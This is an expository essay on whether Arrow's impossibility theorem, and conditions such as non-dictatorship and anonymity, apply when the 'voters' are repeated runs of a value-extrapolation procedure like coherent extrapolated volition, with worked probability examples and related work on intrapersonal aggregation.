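# Whether Arrow's conditions apply when the inputs are repeated runs of one value-idealization procedure

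## Arrow's theorem and the idea of an extrapolation run

Arrow's theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a common decision. The economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1951. It shows that when there are three or more options, no rule for combining several people's rankings of them into a single group ranking can meet a short list of modest-looking conditions.

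A similar problem can arise with only one person. Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that a very capable AI system should serve what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, rather than just what they ask for today. The system would have to simulate that reflection, and ten simulations of the same person may yield ten different rankings. Someone then has to decide how the system should use them. The rankings have the same form as ten ballots, but Arrow wrote his conditions with citizens in mind. Whether they apply to the outputs of a repeated procedure depends on what the conditions are meant to protect.

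### The theorem

Arrow's framework starts from a fixed set of options and a fixed, finite list of voters. Each voter has an ordering, a ranking that is complete (of any two options, one ranks above the other or they tie) and transitive (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C). A profile assigns an ordering to every voter. An aggregation rule maps each profile in its domain to one overall ordering. With three options there are 13 possible orderings, including ties, so three voters can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles.

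The conditions have settled into a standard form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule must give an answer for every logically possible profile.
- Unanimity: if every voter strictly prefers one option to another, so does the overall ordering.
- Independence: the overall ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
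- Non-dictatorship: no single voter has his or her strict preferences adopted in every profile.

Many presentations add a fifth condition, that the output must be complete and transitive, but the definition of an aggregation rule above already includes it. Arrow's theorem is that no aggregation rule meets all four conditions when the number of voters is finite and at least two, and there are at least three options.

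Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, states the result as a claim that any rule that handles every profile and respects unanimity and independence has a dictator. To find the dictator, his first proof begins by showing that if each voter ranks an option B either at the very top or at the very bottom, the overall ordering must also put B at the top or bottom. Otherwise, some option A would rank at least level with B, and B at least level with some other option C. Every voter could then move C above A without moving either past B, because B is at one end of each ranking. By independence, A would still rank at least level with B, and B with C. Transitivity would then put A at least level with C, but unanimity would put C above A, which is a contradiction.

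Next, start with B at the bottom of every ranking, and let the voters move it to the top one at a time. Unanimity puts B at the bottom overall at the start and at the top overall at the end. Some voter's move is therefore the first to change B's overall position, and by the previous step it must take B straight from the bottom to the top. Now let this voter rank A above B and B above C, while everyone else keeps B where it was and ranks A and C in any order. All the voters compare A with B as they did just before her move, when B was last overall, so A beats B. They compare B with C as they did just after her move, when B was first overall, so B beats C. By transitivity A beats C, however the others rank that pair. The same argument with C in the role of B produces a voter who decides between A and B. That voter must be her, since her move alone reversed the overall order of A and B, so she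 is a dictator.

The argument requires a first voter whose move changes the outcome, and only a finite list of voters guarantees that there is one. It doesn't require the voters to be people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that the theorem also applies to other kinds of orderings, such as the several criteria by which one person compares options, but that its force in each case depends on how plausible the conditions are there. The theorem therefore applies to simulated reflections if they produce a finite list of orderings. It is still an open question whether anyone has reason to impose Arrow's conditions in that case.

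A fifth requirement, anonymity, is stronger than non-dictatorship. A rule is anonymous if exchanging orderings among voters never changes the result. Suppose a rule has a dictator, Ann, and at least one other voter, Bob. If Ann ranks A above B and Bob ranks B above A, the overall ordering puts A above B. If they exchange orderings, it puts B above A. The exchange changes the result, so a rule with a dictator cannot be anonymous.

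The converse fails, because a rule with no dictator can still depend on who casts which ballot. For example, four voters might choose between two options by weighted majority, where the first voter's ballot counts twice and each of the others counts once. No voter is a dictator, because the other three outvote the first by three to two when they agree. But if the first and second voters favour A and the other two favour B, A wins by three to two. If the first and third voters then exchange ballots, B wins by the same margin.

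Anonymity implies non-dictatorship only if the domain is varied enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that decides by majority. One member, Zelig, has no opinions of his own and copies whoever sits closest to him. He is therefore always in the majority and counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense, even though majority voting treats all ballots alike. Swapping his ballot with that of a member who disagrees with him would leave him alone against the other two and show that he is not a dictator, but the domain does not include that profile.

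### One person, many runs

The best-known proposal for basing an AI system's goals on idealized reflection is coherent extrapolated volition, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred wants in this sense. Working out a volition in harder cases requires what he called a dynamic, a process that takes knowledge of the person's mind, adds what the person does not know, and returns what he or she would then want. His ideal was to insert new knowledge into a mind, have it think for a year, and see what its opinions would be after fifty years of growing up.

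The more general term is *idealization procedure*, a specified way of working out what a person would value if better informed, more reflective and so on. The idea is older than the AI literature. *Normative extrapolated volition*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this discussion takes place, traces it to reflective equilibrium and to theories on which a person's good is what an ideally informed adviser would recommend. Reflective equilibrium is John Rawls's and Nelson Goodman's method of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit. An *extrapolation run*, or *run*, is one execution of an idealization procedure. To apply Arrow's theorem to runs, one has to assume that each run ends in an ordering of the options. This is a simplification, because an ordering records only the direction of a wish, and Yudkowsky wanted its strength to count too.

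Two runs of one procedure on the same person can end differently because the person's mind can change in different ways during each run. In a harder version of Yudkowsky's example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and he is asked what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. He would need years of education before he could answer, and his mind could change a great deal in that time. Different "Everett branches" of Fred, the parallel versions of him that exist on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, would start from the same brain but would not write the same code, and Yudkowsky thinks they would probably write different AIs.

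Yudkowsky used "spread" to mean unpredictability in where a person's extrapolated volition ends up. For example, a person might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on variables that may be random at the quantum level, fixed but unknown, or fixed but would take too much computation to work out. The order in which a person hears arguments is probably another cause. In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky asked what people would want if they could "consider all the arguments", but this doesn't specify an order. Someone who hears the case for a doctrine before the case against it may interpret everything afterwards in terms of that doctrine. Small differences can also multiply, because, as Yudkowsky observed, a person who is undecided about what kind of person to become carries that uncertainty into hundreds or millions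 of further choices. However, the wish to be better can also reduce spread. Someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

The spread in outputs can have different kinds of causes. If quantum chance decides where Fred's reflection ends, there are only the various endings and their probabilities, and no fact about where it "really" ends. If the ending depends on an unmeasured detail of Fred's brain, there is a definite ending, and the spread reflects the observer's ignorance. The entry on normative extrapolated volition is closer to the second case. It treats what is right for a person at a given moment as a fixed "logical constant", the result of running the extrapolation, and we can only be uncertain about what that result is. On that view, runs with different outputs are attempts at the same answer.

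Yudkowsky advised caution rather than aggregation when the spread is large. Where the course of humankind is not yet predictable, he wrote, the system should leave options open and wait for the decision. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the system should not guess but call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in an orderly way. He also wanted spread to weaken a "do this" faster than a "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80 per cent probability that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow. He thought this may be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

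The advice about open options concerned humanity as a whole. Extending it to the runs of one person is natural, but Yudkowsky did not spell this out. The extension would also sidestep Arrow's theorem more than answer it, because a system that keeps an option open does not rank it against the others, and so does not produce the complete ordering that an aggregation rule must return. Keeping options open is attractive when waiting does little harm, but it does not help when the options are mutually exclusive and one of them will happen anyway.

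Yudkowsky called the essay "already obsolete" in the text itself, two days after writing it. He said he had conflated two purposes: a first process whose only job is to ask what process humanity would want next, and a lasting arrangement for people to live under. He now assigned the rules for how agreement earns influence, including the asymmetry between "do" and "don't", to the lasting arrangement. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki summary, says he considered the whole proposal obsolete almost at once, but the essay supports only the narrower reading that he was correcting this conflation. The correction leaves spread unchanged, though he had introduced it as an ad hoc quantity that better theory would probably replace. He also repeated the advice about open options in his answers to readers' questions.

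### Runs and persons

Yudkowsky's proposal involves two kinds of variety that are easy to confuse. One person's reflection may end in different places, and different people's reflections may end in different places from one another even if each person's ending is perfectly predictable. His definition of coherence covers both, since it describes strong agreement between many individual volitions that are themselves "unspread". He gave the example of an AI system that might be 99 per cent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 per cent of the population agreeing on some proposition. The 78 to 82 per cent is the share of people who agree, while the 99 per cent measures how well the outcome can be predicted and would still make sense for a population of one person.

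Three citizens with three different settled rankings and one citizen whose reflection ends in each of those rankings a third of the time can produce the very same list of orderings. In the first situation three people have something to lose from the choice of rule; in the second, one does. Arrow's theorem was made for the population of persons. Whether its conditions also bind runs is a question about the single citizen. (In Yudkowsky's full proposal the layers are not cleanly separable, since he wanted each person extrapolated in interaction with others, so that a run of Fred contains a good deal of his neighbours.)

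We can model each run of the procedure on one person as an independent draw from a probability distribution over orderings, called the run distribution. Let p(R) be the probability that a run ends in ordering R. The probability that n runs yield the orderings R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ in that sequence is then the product p(R₁) × p(R₂) × … × p(Rₙ).

Independence requires that every run start from the same snapshot of the person and that no run see what another has concluded. If the runs differ because of an unmeasured detail of the brain, the designer must also guess that detail afresh for each run, because runs that share a guess will tend to share an ending. Under independence, the probability of a list of outputs is the product of the probabilities of the individual outputs. The order of the factors doesn't affect the product, so whenever a list can occur, every reordering of it can occur with the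 same probability. If the procedure can also end in two orderings that strictly disagree about some pair of options, no run can be a Zelig, which counts as a dictator only because its strict preferences always match the collective ordering. Anonymity then implies non-dictatorship for runs, just as it does for voters with an unrestricted domain.

### A run distribution with a cycle

Suppose a procedure applied to one person can produce three rankings: A over B over C with probability 0.40, B over C over A with probability 0.35, and C over A over B with probability 0.25. An obvious way to combine these is to compare the options in pairs and choose the more probable ordering of each pair.

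| How the run ends | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | 0.40 | A | B | A |
| B over C over A | 0.35 | B | B | C |
| C over A over B | 0.25 | A | C | C |
| Probability of the majority side | | A: 0.65 | B: 0.75 | C: 0.60 |

A beats B, since the endings that rank A above B have a combined probability of 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. B beats C with 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75. But C beats A with 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, whereas transitivity would require A to beat C. The pairwise results therefore form a cycle, and whichever option the AI system selects, endings with a combined probability of at least 0.60 rank one particular other option above it.

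Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, for voters. The usual textbook case assigns each of the three rankings to a third of the group. The paradox depends only on the sizes of these shares, so probabilities can replace numbers of voters. Pairwise majority satisfies unanimity, independence and anonymity, but it does not always return an ordering, so it is not an aggregation rule on an unrestricted domain. Each run in the example ends in a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when someone combines the rankings. The example therefore does not involve what Yudkowsky separately called muddle, a volition that contradicts itself.

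More runs make the majority verdicts more likely to form a cycle. With three runs, a cycle forms only if each of the three endings occurs once, which has probability 6 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.21. In the other 79 per cent of cases, at least two runs agree, and their shared ordering determines the majority verdict on every pair. With any odd number of runs, the verdicts form a cycle exactly when no ending accounts for more than half of the runs. All three endings have probabilities below one half, so a long series of runs will almost always produce a cycle. At 101 runs, the probability of a cycle is already about 98 per cent.

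## What non-dictatorship and anonymity protect, for persons and for runs

The cycle among Fred's three possible endings disappears if the system's designer picks one run, such as run 7, and adopts whatever ordering it produces. This rule handles every profile, always gives a complete and transitive ordering, and satisfies unanimity and independence. It violates only one of Arrow's four conditions, non-dictatorship. Among citizens, that would be reason enough to reject the rule. Whether it is also a reason to reject it for runs depends on what makes a dictator objectionable.

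### What the conditions do for persons

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow called his conditions "value judgments" that express citizens' sovereignty and rationality in a general form. He did not present them as self-evident. Non-dictatorship has attracted very little discussion. In *What's in an axiom?*, Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) complain more broadly that social choice theorists rarely reflect on the nature of their axioms beyond the technical needs of their current project.

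A dictatorship wrongs the other citizens in several ways. If Ann is the dictator, Bob has to live with the outcome as much as she does, but his wishes can never prevail against hers, so the rule treats his life as if it mattered less. The rule also distributes power unfairly, because people use a share of power to defend their interests and Ann holds all of it. Finally, it leaves everyone else subject to her will, because even if she always chose what they wanted, they would get it only because she agreed.

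These objections concern power, which Arrow's definition captures only indirectly, as the case of Zelig showed. The social choice theorist Aanund Hylland, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that in a single profile a "dictator" may just have been on the winning side of every issue in a democratic vote. A dictator's power becomes visible only in profiles where she disagrees with everyone else and still prevails.

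The usual defence of anonymity also appeals to equality. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two candidates that treats voters alike (anonymity), treats candidates alike and responds properly to changes in the votes. But *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann‐Caruthers and colleagues, 2021) shows that a rule can give all voters identical roles without being anonymous.

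For example, suppose nine voters sit on three committees of three. Each committee decides between A and B by majority, and the option that wins in at least two committees wins overall. Every voter has the same role. If A has four supporters, two on one committee and two on another, A wins. If one of them then exchanges ballots with a supporter of B on the third committee, A wins only one committee and loses overall.

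*Transitive permutation groups and equipotent voting rules* (1980) calls this weaker kind of equality "equipotency" and recommends it as a less restrictive fairness criterion than anonymity. Bartholdi and colleagues show that an equipotent rule can still let a small group settle the outcome. The group's share of the population can approach zero as the population grows, but its size is never below the square root of the population, which is a thousand for a million voters. Someone who cares only that voters have identical roles could therefore accept rules that anonymity excludes.

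### Whether runs have the same claims

Writers on extrapolated volition have applied Arrow's conditions to persons. In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (LessWrong, 2011, posted as lukeprog), Luke Muehlhauser imagined a system whose simulated people come to share the same beliefs but not the same preferences. He listed four criteria for the goals the system should derive from those preferences. "Non-dictatorship" requires that no single person's preferences dictate what the AI does. "Determinism" requires the AI to make the same decision whenever it faces the same choices with the same utility function (the numbers that represent how much it values each outcome). The other two were versions of unanimity and independence.

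He concluded that the system could meet all four only if people's preferences came with comparable strengths, and he thought neuroscientists had found a unit for measuring these strengths, the firing rate of neurons. Wei Dai commented that few people regard ordinal preferences as the main difficulty. Economists routinely represent each person's preferences by a utility function, but there is no obvious way to put different people's functions on a common scale.

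Both sides of this exchange assume that each person contributes one set of preferences. A system could instead extrapolate everyone ten times, keep only each person's seventh run, and combine the results by some fair method. No person would dictate the outcome, so the system would satisfy lukeprog's non-dictatorship criterion, even though the seventh run alone would determine what each person contributes.

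The objections to a dictator are also hard to restate for runs. Suppose ten runs of Fred's reflection end differently and the system adopts the seventh. Fred, not the other nine runs, lives with the outcome, because on the ordinary picture a run is a calculation about Fred that finishes once it has produced an ordering. A run has no interests that it would need power to defend. The seventh run also doesn't impose someone else's will on the others, since all ten are extrapolations of the same man.

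Fred might object that he does not recognise the person whose ranking now governs his life. Yudkowsky raised this worry when he asked whether today's Fred would recognise any of the future Freds, who had learned so much and rejected so many of their people's beliefs. The objection is to relying on distant extrapolations at all, so it would be just as strong if the system gave all ten runs an equal say.

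### Letting one run decide

Citizen 7 is a particular person whose outlook the others would have to live under, whereas run 7 is only a position in a sequence. If the runs are independent draws from the same distribution, the seventh of ten is as likely as any other to produce a given ordering. A designer who decides beforehand to follow run 7 is therefore drawing one ordering at random from that distribution, and she doesn't need to carry out the other nine runs.

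In the example with the cycle, two independent draws produce the same ordering with probability 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345, and different orderings with probability 0.655. Each ordering has a different option at the top, so if the designer started again from the same snapshot of Fred, the system would pursue a different first choice about two times in three.

Fred can complain that this choice is arbitrary and wastes information, but not that it is unfair. The only reason the designer can give him for pursuing A rather than B is that the draw came out that way, and she ignored evidence about him that she could have had. The waste matters most when a rare ending is terrible. Suppose 1 per cent of runs end with Fred converted to a violent doctrine that the other 99 per cent reject. A single draw has a 1 per cent chance of putting that doctrine in charge, while a majority vote of 101 runs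 would practically never do so.

The single draw still has advantages. It always returns a ranking that Fred could reach by reflection, which some methods of combining rankings do not. For example, the designer might give each option two points for a first place and one for a second, weighted by the probability of each ending. B then scores 1.10, A 1.05 and C 0.85, so the combined ranking is B over A over C, a ranking that no run produces.

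The draw also gives each ending the same chance it would have if Fred lived the reflection out himself. If quantum chance decides where his reflection ends, further runs can reveal only those chances.

The loss of information may also matter little. One way to measure it is by how well the chosen ordering would match a further run. A over B over C matches a further run on an average of 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.80 of the three pairs, more than any other ordering does. An ordering drawn at random matches it on an average of 1.69. For this distribution, the designer gains rather little by learning all the probabilities.

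Yudkowsky was relaxed about some accidents of this kind. He imagined that the AI's random seeds, the numbers that start off its random choices, might determine who ends up ruling Australia. He saw little point in fighting over the seeds and offered, half in jest, to settle them by rolling thirteen six-sided dice. He was equally relaxed about the possibility that different acceptable starting procedures might lead to different stable results, as long as each result was a good place to live. His view supports a random draw when every outcome is acceptable, but not when some are disastrous. It is also in tension with his own advice that a system facing a chaotic extrapolation should not guess.

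If the designer does draw at random, she should draw once and keep the result. With a fresh draw for every decision, the system could choose differently when it faced the same options twice, which would violate at least the spirit of lukeprog's determinism criterion. Fresh draws could also bring the cycle back. If separate draws settle A against B, B against C and C against A, the three verdicts form a cycle with probability 0.65 × 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.40, or about 0.33.

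Non-dictatorship is a sensible default for runs, but runs have no right to it. A designer can reasonably set it aside if more runs would take a lot of resources and all the likely outcomes are tolerable.

### A new reason for anonymity

Anonymity among runs can be justified without appealing to equal standing, because every reordering of a list of independent draws is equally probable. Once the designer knows how many runs ended in each ordering, she learns nothing more about Fred from finding out which run ended where. If a rule's result changes when two runs exchange outputs, the result depends on the accident of which run produced which ordering.

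This supports anonymity among runs more strongly than equal roles support it among voters. Nine voters who want only identical roles might be content with the three committees described above, but with nine runs the committees waste information. Each run in the example ranks A above B with probability 0.65, so most of the distribution supports that ranking. A plain majority of the nine runs finds it with probability 0.83, and the committee rule finds it with probability 0.81.

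Breaking anonymity can be harmless among runs when it would be serious among people. Suppose there are two runs and the designer lets the first prevail whenever they disagree. If the runs are of equal quality, this is as good as tossing a coin and leaves nobody worse off, whereas the same rule for two voters would make the first a dictator.

### When labels carry information

The argument fails if the designer knows that some runs are better than others. For example, the first run might have simulated fifty years of reflection and the others only a week. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Condorcet's jury theorem, a classic argument for trusting majorities, assumes that every juror has an equal and independent chance of being right. Runs of unequal depth do not satisfy this assumption.

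Suppose there is a fact about whether Fred would rank A above B, and both answers are equally likely in advance. Run 1 gives the right answer with probability 0.9, and runs 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each. If run 1 disagrees with both of the others, either it is right and they are wrong (probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144), or it is wrong and they are right (probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036). Run 1 is therefore four times as likely to be right as the other two. The most accurate rule always follows run 1, which makes run 1 a dictator on this question.

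Greater expertise would not justify the same arrangement among citizens. Yudkowsky held that even the programmers of such a system do not deserve, a priori, a larger vote than anyone else. A citizen who knows best can still wrong the others by ruling them, but deferring to a more reliable run does not wrong the other runs. However, the calculation assumes there is a right answer. If quantum chance decides where Fred's reflection ends, one run can be better than another only by following the idealization procedure more faithfully.

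Copied runs cause a different problem. Suppose four of seven independent runs rank A above B and three rank B above A. A software fault then records one of the runs that favour B two extra times. B now leads five to four, although no further reflection has taken place. An anonymous rule cannot correct the mistake, because it treats these nine records the same as nine separate runs with the same outputs.

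Runs can also be correlated without being copies. Suppose a scan of Fred's brain leaves one detail unmeasured, and the detail has two equally likely values. If 900 runs assume the first value and 100 assume the second, a simple count gives the first nine times the weight of the second, even though they are equally likely. The designer should calculate the frequencies separately for each value and then give the two values equal weight. If all 1,000 runs assumed the same value, their labels would again carry no information and anonymity would do no harm. But the runs would then show only what follows from that value, however many runs there were.

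The designer may also choose which runs the aggregation rule receives. Yudkowsky discussed a similar danger for whole extrapolation procedures. If the first attempt to extrapolate humanity turned out badly, the programmers might try again from another starting point, such as an idealized generic human. He thought they should have about three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). He called it "gerrymandering" to look through acceptable solutions for one that especially suited the programmers, and he thought they should be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen.

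A designer can gerrymander the runs of one person in the same way. Suppose she wants Fred's ranking to put C first, and a single run does so with probability 0.25. If she can repeat the run and keep the output she likes, the chance that at least one run puts C first is 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58 with three runs and about 0.99 with sixteen. Anonymity does not prevent this, because she can treat all the reported runs equally and leave the others out.

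Here Fred does have a complaint about fairness, because he is subject to the designer's will, though not to that of any run. She can remedy this by committing to the number of runs and their random seeds before she sees any output, and then counting every run. Dice would be a reasonable way to choose the seeds.

### If runs contain minds

The case against fairness between runs assumes that a run has nothing at stake. That may be false if a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is itself a person. Asked about this, Yudkowsky replied that people can imagine and extrapolate one another, at least approximately, without creating new people, but he did not claim to have solved the problem. He accepted that a ban on sentient simulations might limit how accurately a system could predict individuals, and he worried that it might also bias the extrapolation or block it on particular moral questions,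 including which simulations count as sentient.

If runs are conscious, the designer has obligations to them. Most obviously, she should not make them suffer, and she may not be entitled to switch them off when they have delivered an answer. It takes a further argument to show that they are also entitled to an equal say in what happens after they end. Citizens are entitled to an equal say largely because they will live with the result, and a simulation that has ended will not. But people also care about what happens after their deaths. A simulated Fred who has spent fifty years thinking about his family's future may care about it as much as the original does, and he may reasonably object if the designer ignores his conclusion because she follows only run 7 and he was in a different run.

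In that case, a random draw would have some claim to be fair, since every simulated Fred would have the same chance of prevailing, but it would still leave the others subject to the winner's will. The number of runs the designer chooses would also matter more under equal treatment, because each additional run would create another person with a claim. A designer who could create voters at will would have a great deal of power over the outcome, even under an anonymous rule.

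Fairness might also matter if the runs are not conscious but Fred identifies with them. He may think of each ending as someone he could become, and feel that a system that always follows one ending betrays the others. Philosophers and economists have also treated one person's selves as members of a group in other contexts. But unlike citizens, Fred's possible futures do not have to live together. At most one of them will exist, so the others will not be there to suffer the outcome.

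Identification does not clearly support equal weights either. Fred may feel close to the ending in which he becomes a patient teacher and want nothing to do with the one in which he becomes a fanatic. If his sense of identification gives the endings their claims, those claims will be as unequal as his attachments. This is a reason to consult Fred about the weights rather than impose anonymity. The argument from conscious simulations is therefore much stronger than the other argument for fairness between runs, but it depends on how the designer builds the procedure.

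### Several people with many runs each

Treating all runs alike can also be unfair to the people they represent. Suppose a system has to choose between A and B for Ann, Bob and Carla. It has extrapolated Ann's values 1,000 times and Bob's and Carla's 100 times each.

| Person | Runs | Rank A above B | Rank B above A | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Bob | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
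| Carla | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| All runs pooled | 1,200 | 620 | 580 | 52% |

If the system pools the runs and takes a majority, A wins by 620 to 580. The rule is anonymous between runs, since swapping the outputs of any two runs doesn't change the count. But it gives Ann ten times the weight of Bob or Carla. If each person has equal weight, B wins, because two of the three people lean strongly towards B and the average of the three shares for A is about 27 per cent.

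The designer may have run Ann more often simply because her reflection is more evenly divided than the others', so estimating her shares with the same precision takes more runs. Pooling the runs would then give more weight to people who are harder to predict. But a more precise estimate of what Ann would want is no reason to give her wishes more weight.

In a comment on lukeprog's post, roystgnr described a similar problem with the strength of preferences. Someone able to modify his own mind could multiply all his utilities by 100, which would not change any of his own decisions but would give him many more "votes" in a system that added up everyone's utilities. Extra runs would likewise give a person more votes in a system that counts runs.

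The solution is to give each person a total weight of one and divide it equally among that person's runs. Each of Ann's runs then counts for one thousandth, and each of Bob's for one hundredth. Swapping the outputs of two of Ann's runs still changes nothing, but swapping the outputs of one of her runs and one of Bob's may change the result, so the rule is no longer anonymous across all 1,200 runs. It is still anonymous among each person's runs, because their labels carry no information, and it treats the three people equally, because each has a claim to equal standing. The result depends on the share of a person's runs that produce each output, not on the number of runs. *Anonymity in large societies* similarly extends anonymity to infinite populations by requiring equal treatment of coalitions of equal size.

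## Earlier uses of Arrow's theorem inside one person

Economists and philosophers applied Arrow's theorem to single people long before anyone proposed to simulate a person's reflection. In their work, the voters are parts of one person, such as her criteria, her identities, her past and future selves, or the moral theories she finds plausible. These voters differ from runs in that she can describe what each one stands for before she knows how it ranks the options, which affects whether she has reason to treat them alike.

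### Criteria and inner voices

In a 1986 essay on Arrow's theorem and the individual decision-maker, Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause treated one person's conflicting points of view as the voters. They drew on Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. David Kelsey, also in 1986, analysed internal conflict in a similar way, with a person's objectives as the voters. Kenneth May had published an experiment on conflicting criteria in 1954.

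Someone might rank flats by rent, light and distance from work. If her method of combining the three rankings handles every possible combination of rankings and satisfies unanimity and independence, Arrow's theorem implies that one criterion always prevails. Whether she should mind depends on the criterion. Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, notes that Kelsey discussed how counter-intuitive this kind of dominance is when the objectives are very narrow. For example, it would be much stranger for a family to let the distance to the nearest bus stop decide where they live than to let the children's safety decide it.

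Anonymity is doubtful for criteria for the same reason. Gaertner's (2018) survey of the theorem's influence outside economics, *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, quotes Maarten Franssen's remark that in engineering design equally important criteria "would rather be the exception". Gaertner replies that Arrow's framework can accommodate criteria of unequal importance, because an engineer can count an important criterion several times or add a closely related one. There is less agreement about dictatorship. Marcel Weber would let fruitfulness dictate the choice between scientific theories, while Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson hold that it is irrational for an engineer to let one criterion decide everything.

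The argument for equal weights is stronger for runs than for criteria. An engineer can defend counting safety twice by explaining why safety matters, but a designer can't defend counting run 7 twice in this way, because before the run finishes she knows only that it is another draw from the run distribution.

In 1985, Susan Hurley raised a more basic objection. She argued that Arrow's conditions cannot be reconciled with the philosophical view that evaluations *supervene* on non-evaluative facts, meaning that two options cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other respect. For example, if one criterion ranks flats by rent, unrestricted domain requires an answer both when flat A ranks first by rent and when it ranks last, but only one ranking by rent is possible while the rents stay the same. If the rents may change between profiles, the options themselves have changed, and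 it is unclear why the overall ranking of two flats should stay the same, as independence can require.

This objection is weaker against runs. Fred's runs can rank the same flats at the same rents differently because each run changes Fred. If a flat's value to Fred depends on facts about him as well as the flat, the rankings can vary without violating supervenience.

### Identities that leave options unranked

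Binder's voters are a person's identities, such as being a parent, a doctor or a Buddhist. An identity need not have a view about every pair of options. Joseph Raz, whom Binder cites, argued that many people cannot rank their children against sums of money without betraying what it means to them to be a parent. Binder therefore represents each identity by a *partial ordering*, which is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked, and asks whether the person can combine these into one overall preference. Her conditions differ slightly from Arrow's:

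- Unrestricted domain: the procedure must handle every combination of partial orderings.
- Minimal identity decisiveness: for each pair of options, there is some identity that settles the pair whenever all the others leave it unranked.
- Monotonicity: if A ranks above B overall, it still does after a change in the profile, provided that every identity that ranked A above B continues to do so and none that left the pair unranked now ranks B above A.
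- Transitivity: the overall preference must be transitive, although it may be incomplete.

Monotonicity implies Arrow's independence condition, since it depends only on how the identities treat the pair of options in question. Binder's first theorem is that with at least two identities and three options, any procedure that meets all four conditions gives the person the same ranking as a single identity, including any pairs that identity leaves unranked.

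The proof starts with three options, A, B and C. If a different identity settled each pair, one could rank A above B, another B above C and a third C above A, with all other comparisons left open. The overall preference would then be a cycle. So some identity must settle at least two of the pairs, and by transitivity it also settles the third.

This identity's ranking prevails even when all the others oppose it. Suppose it ranks A above C and C above B, while all the others rank B above A and do not compare C with anything. Since only this identity compares A with C and C with B, A beats C and C beats B overall. By transitivity, A beats B overall.

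If this identity leaves two options unranked, the overall ranking must leave them unranked too. Suppose instead that it leaves A and B unranked, but the other identities put A above B overall. Suppose also that it ranks C above A without comparing C with B, and that no other identity compares C with either option. The overall ranking then puts C above A and A above B, so by transitivity it puts C above B. But no identity has compared C with B, and this contradicts Binder's separate result that a pair nobody ranks must stay unranked.

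A natural remedy would be a hierarchy, in which a second identity decides whatever the first leaves undecided. This works for complete orderings with ties but can produce a cycle when the orderings are partial. If the first identity ranks only C above A, and the second ranks A over B over C, then C beats A, A beats B, and B beats C.

Binder's second theorem uses a condition that spreads power more evenly. *Identity decisiveness* requires that an identity's ranking of a pair prevails whenever no other identity ranks that pair. With at least two identities and four options, no procedure can meet this condition on an unrestricted domain, even if the overall preference only has to avoid cycles. For example, suppose a doctor who is also an environmentalist is choosing among four jobs. As a doctor, she ranks A above B and C above D. As an environmentalist, she ranks B above C and D above A. Neither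 identity ranks any other pair, so all four rankings prevail and form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A.

These theorems apply to runs only if a run may end without ranking some of the options. That is realistic, because a person could reflect for fifty years and still have no view about a choice. Anonymity makes the problem worse. It requires that swapping outputs between runs never change the result, so if one run decides the ranking of a pair whenever the others leave it unranked, every run must have the same power. Minimal identity decisiveness and anonymity therefore imply identity decisiveness, and the four-option cycle follows.

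However, a designer can reject identity decisiveness for runs more easily than a person can for her identities. The doctor's medical identity may leave two jobs unranked because their difference has nothing to do with medicine, which is no reason to ignore her environmental view. Fred's runs, by contrast, all address the same question. If 999 of them leave a pair unranked and one ranks it, the 999 are evidence that reflection does not settle the matter for him, and the designer can reasonably refuse to let the remaining run determine the result.

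Binder's own solution is to restrict the profiles to those that satisfy *value consistency*. This condition requires that if some identity ranks A above B, and the same or another identity ranks B above C, then some identity ranks A above C. The doctor's rankings of the four jobs violate it, because one of her identities ranks A above B and the other ranks B above C, but neither compares A with C.

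Binder proposes the *modified intersection rule* for profiles that satisfy value consistency, which ranks A above B overall if at least one identity ranks A above B and none ranks B above A. The resulting ranking is transitive. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C. By value consistency, some identity ranks A above C. If another identity ranked C above A, then, because some identity ranks A above B, value consistency would require some identity to rank C above B, which contradicts the assumption that B beats C. The rule also satisfies identity decisiveness and monotonicity, and no identity can impose a preference that another identity opposes.

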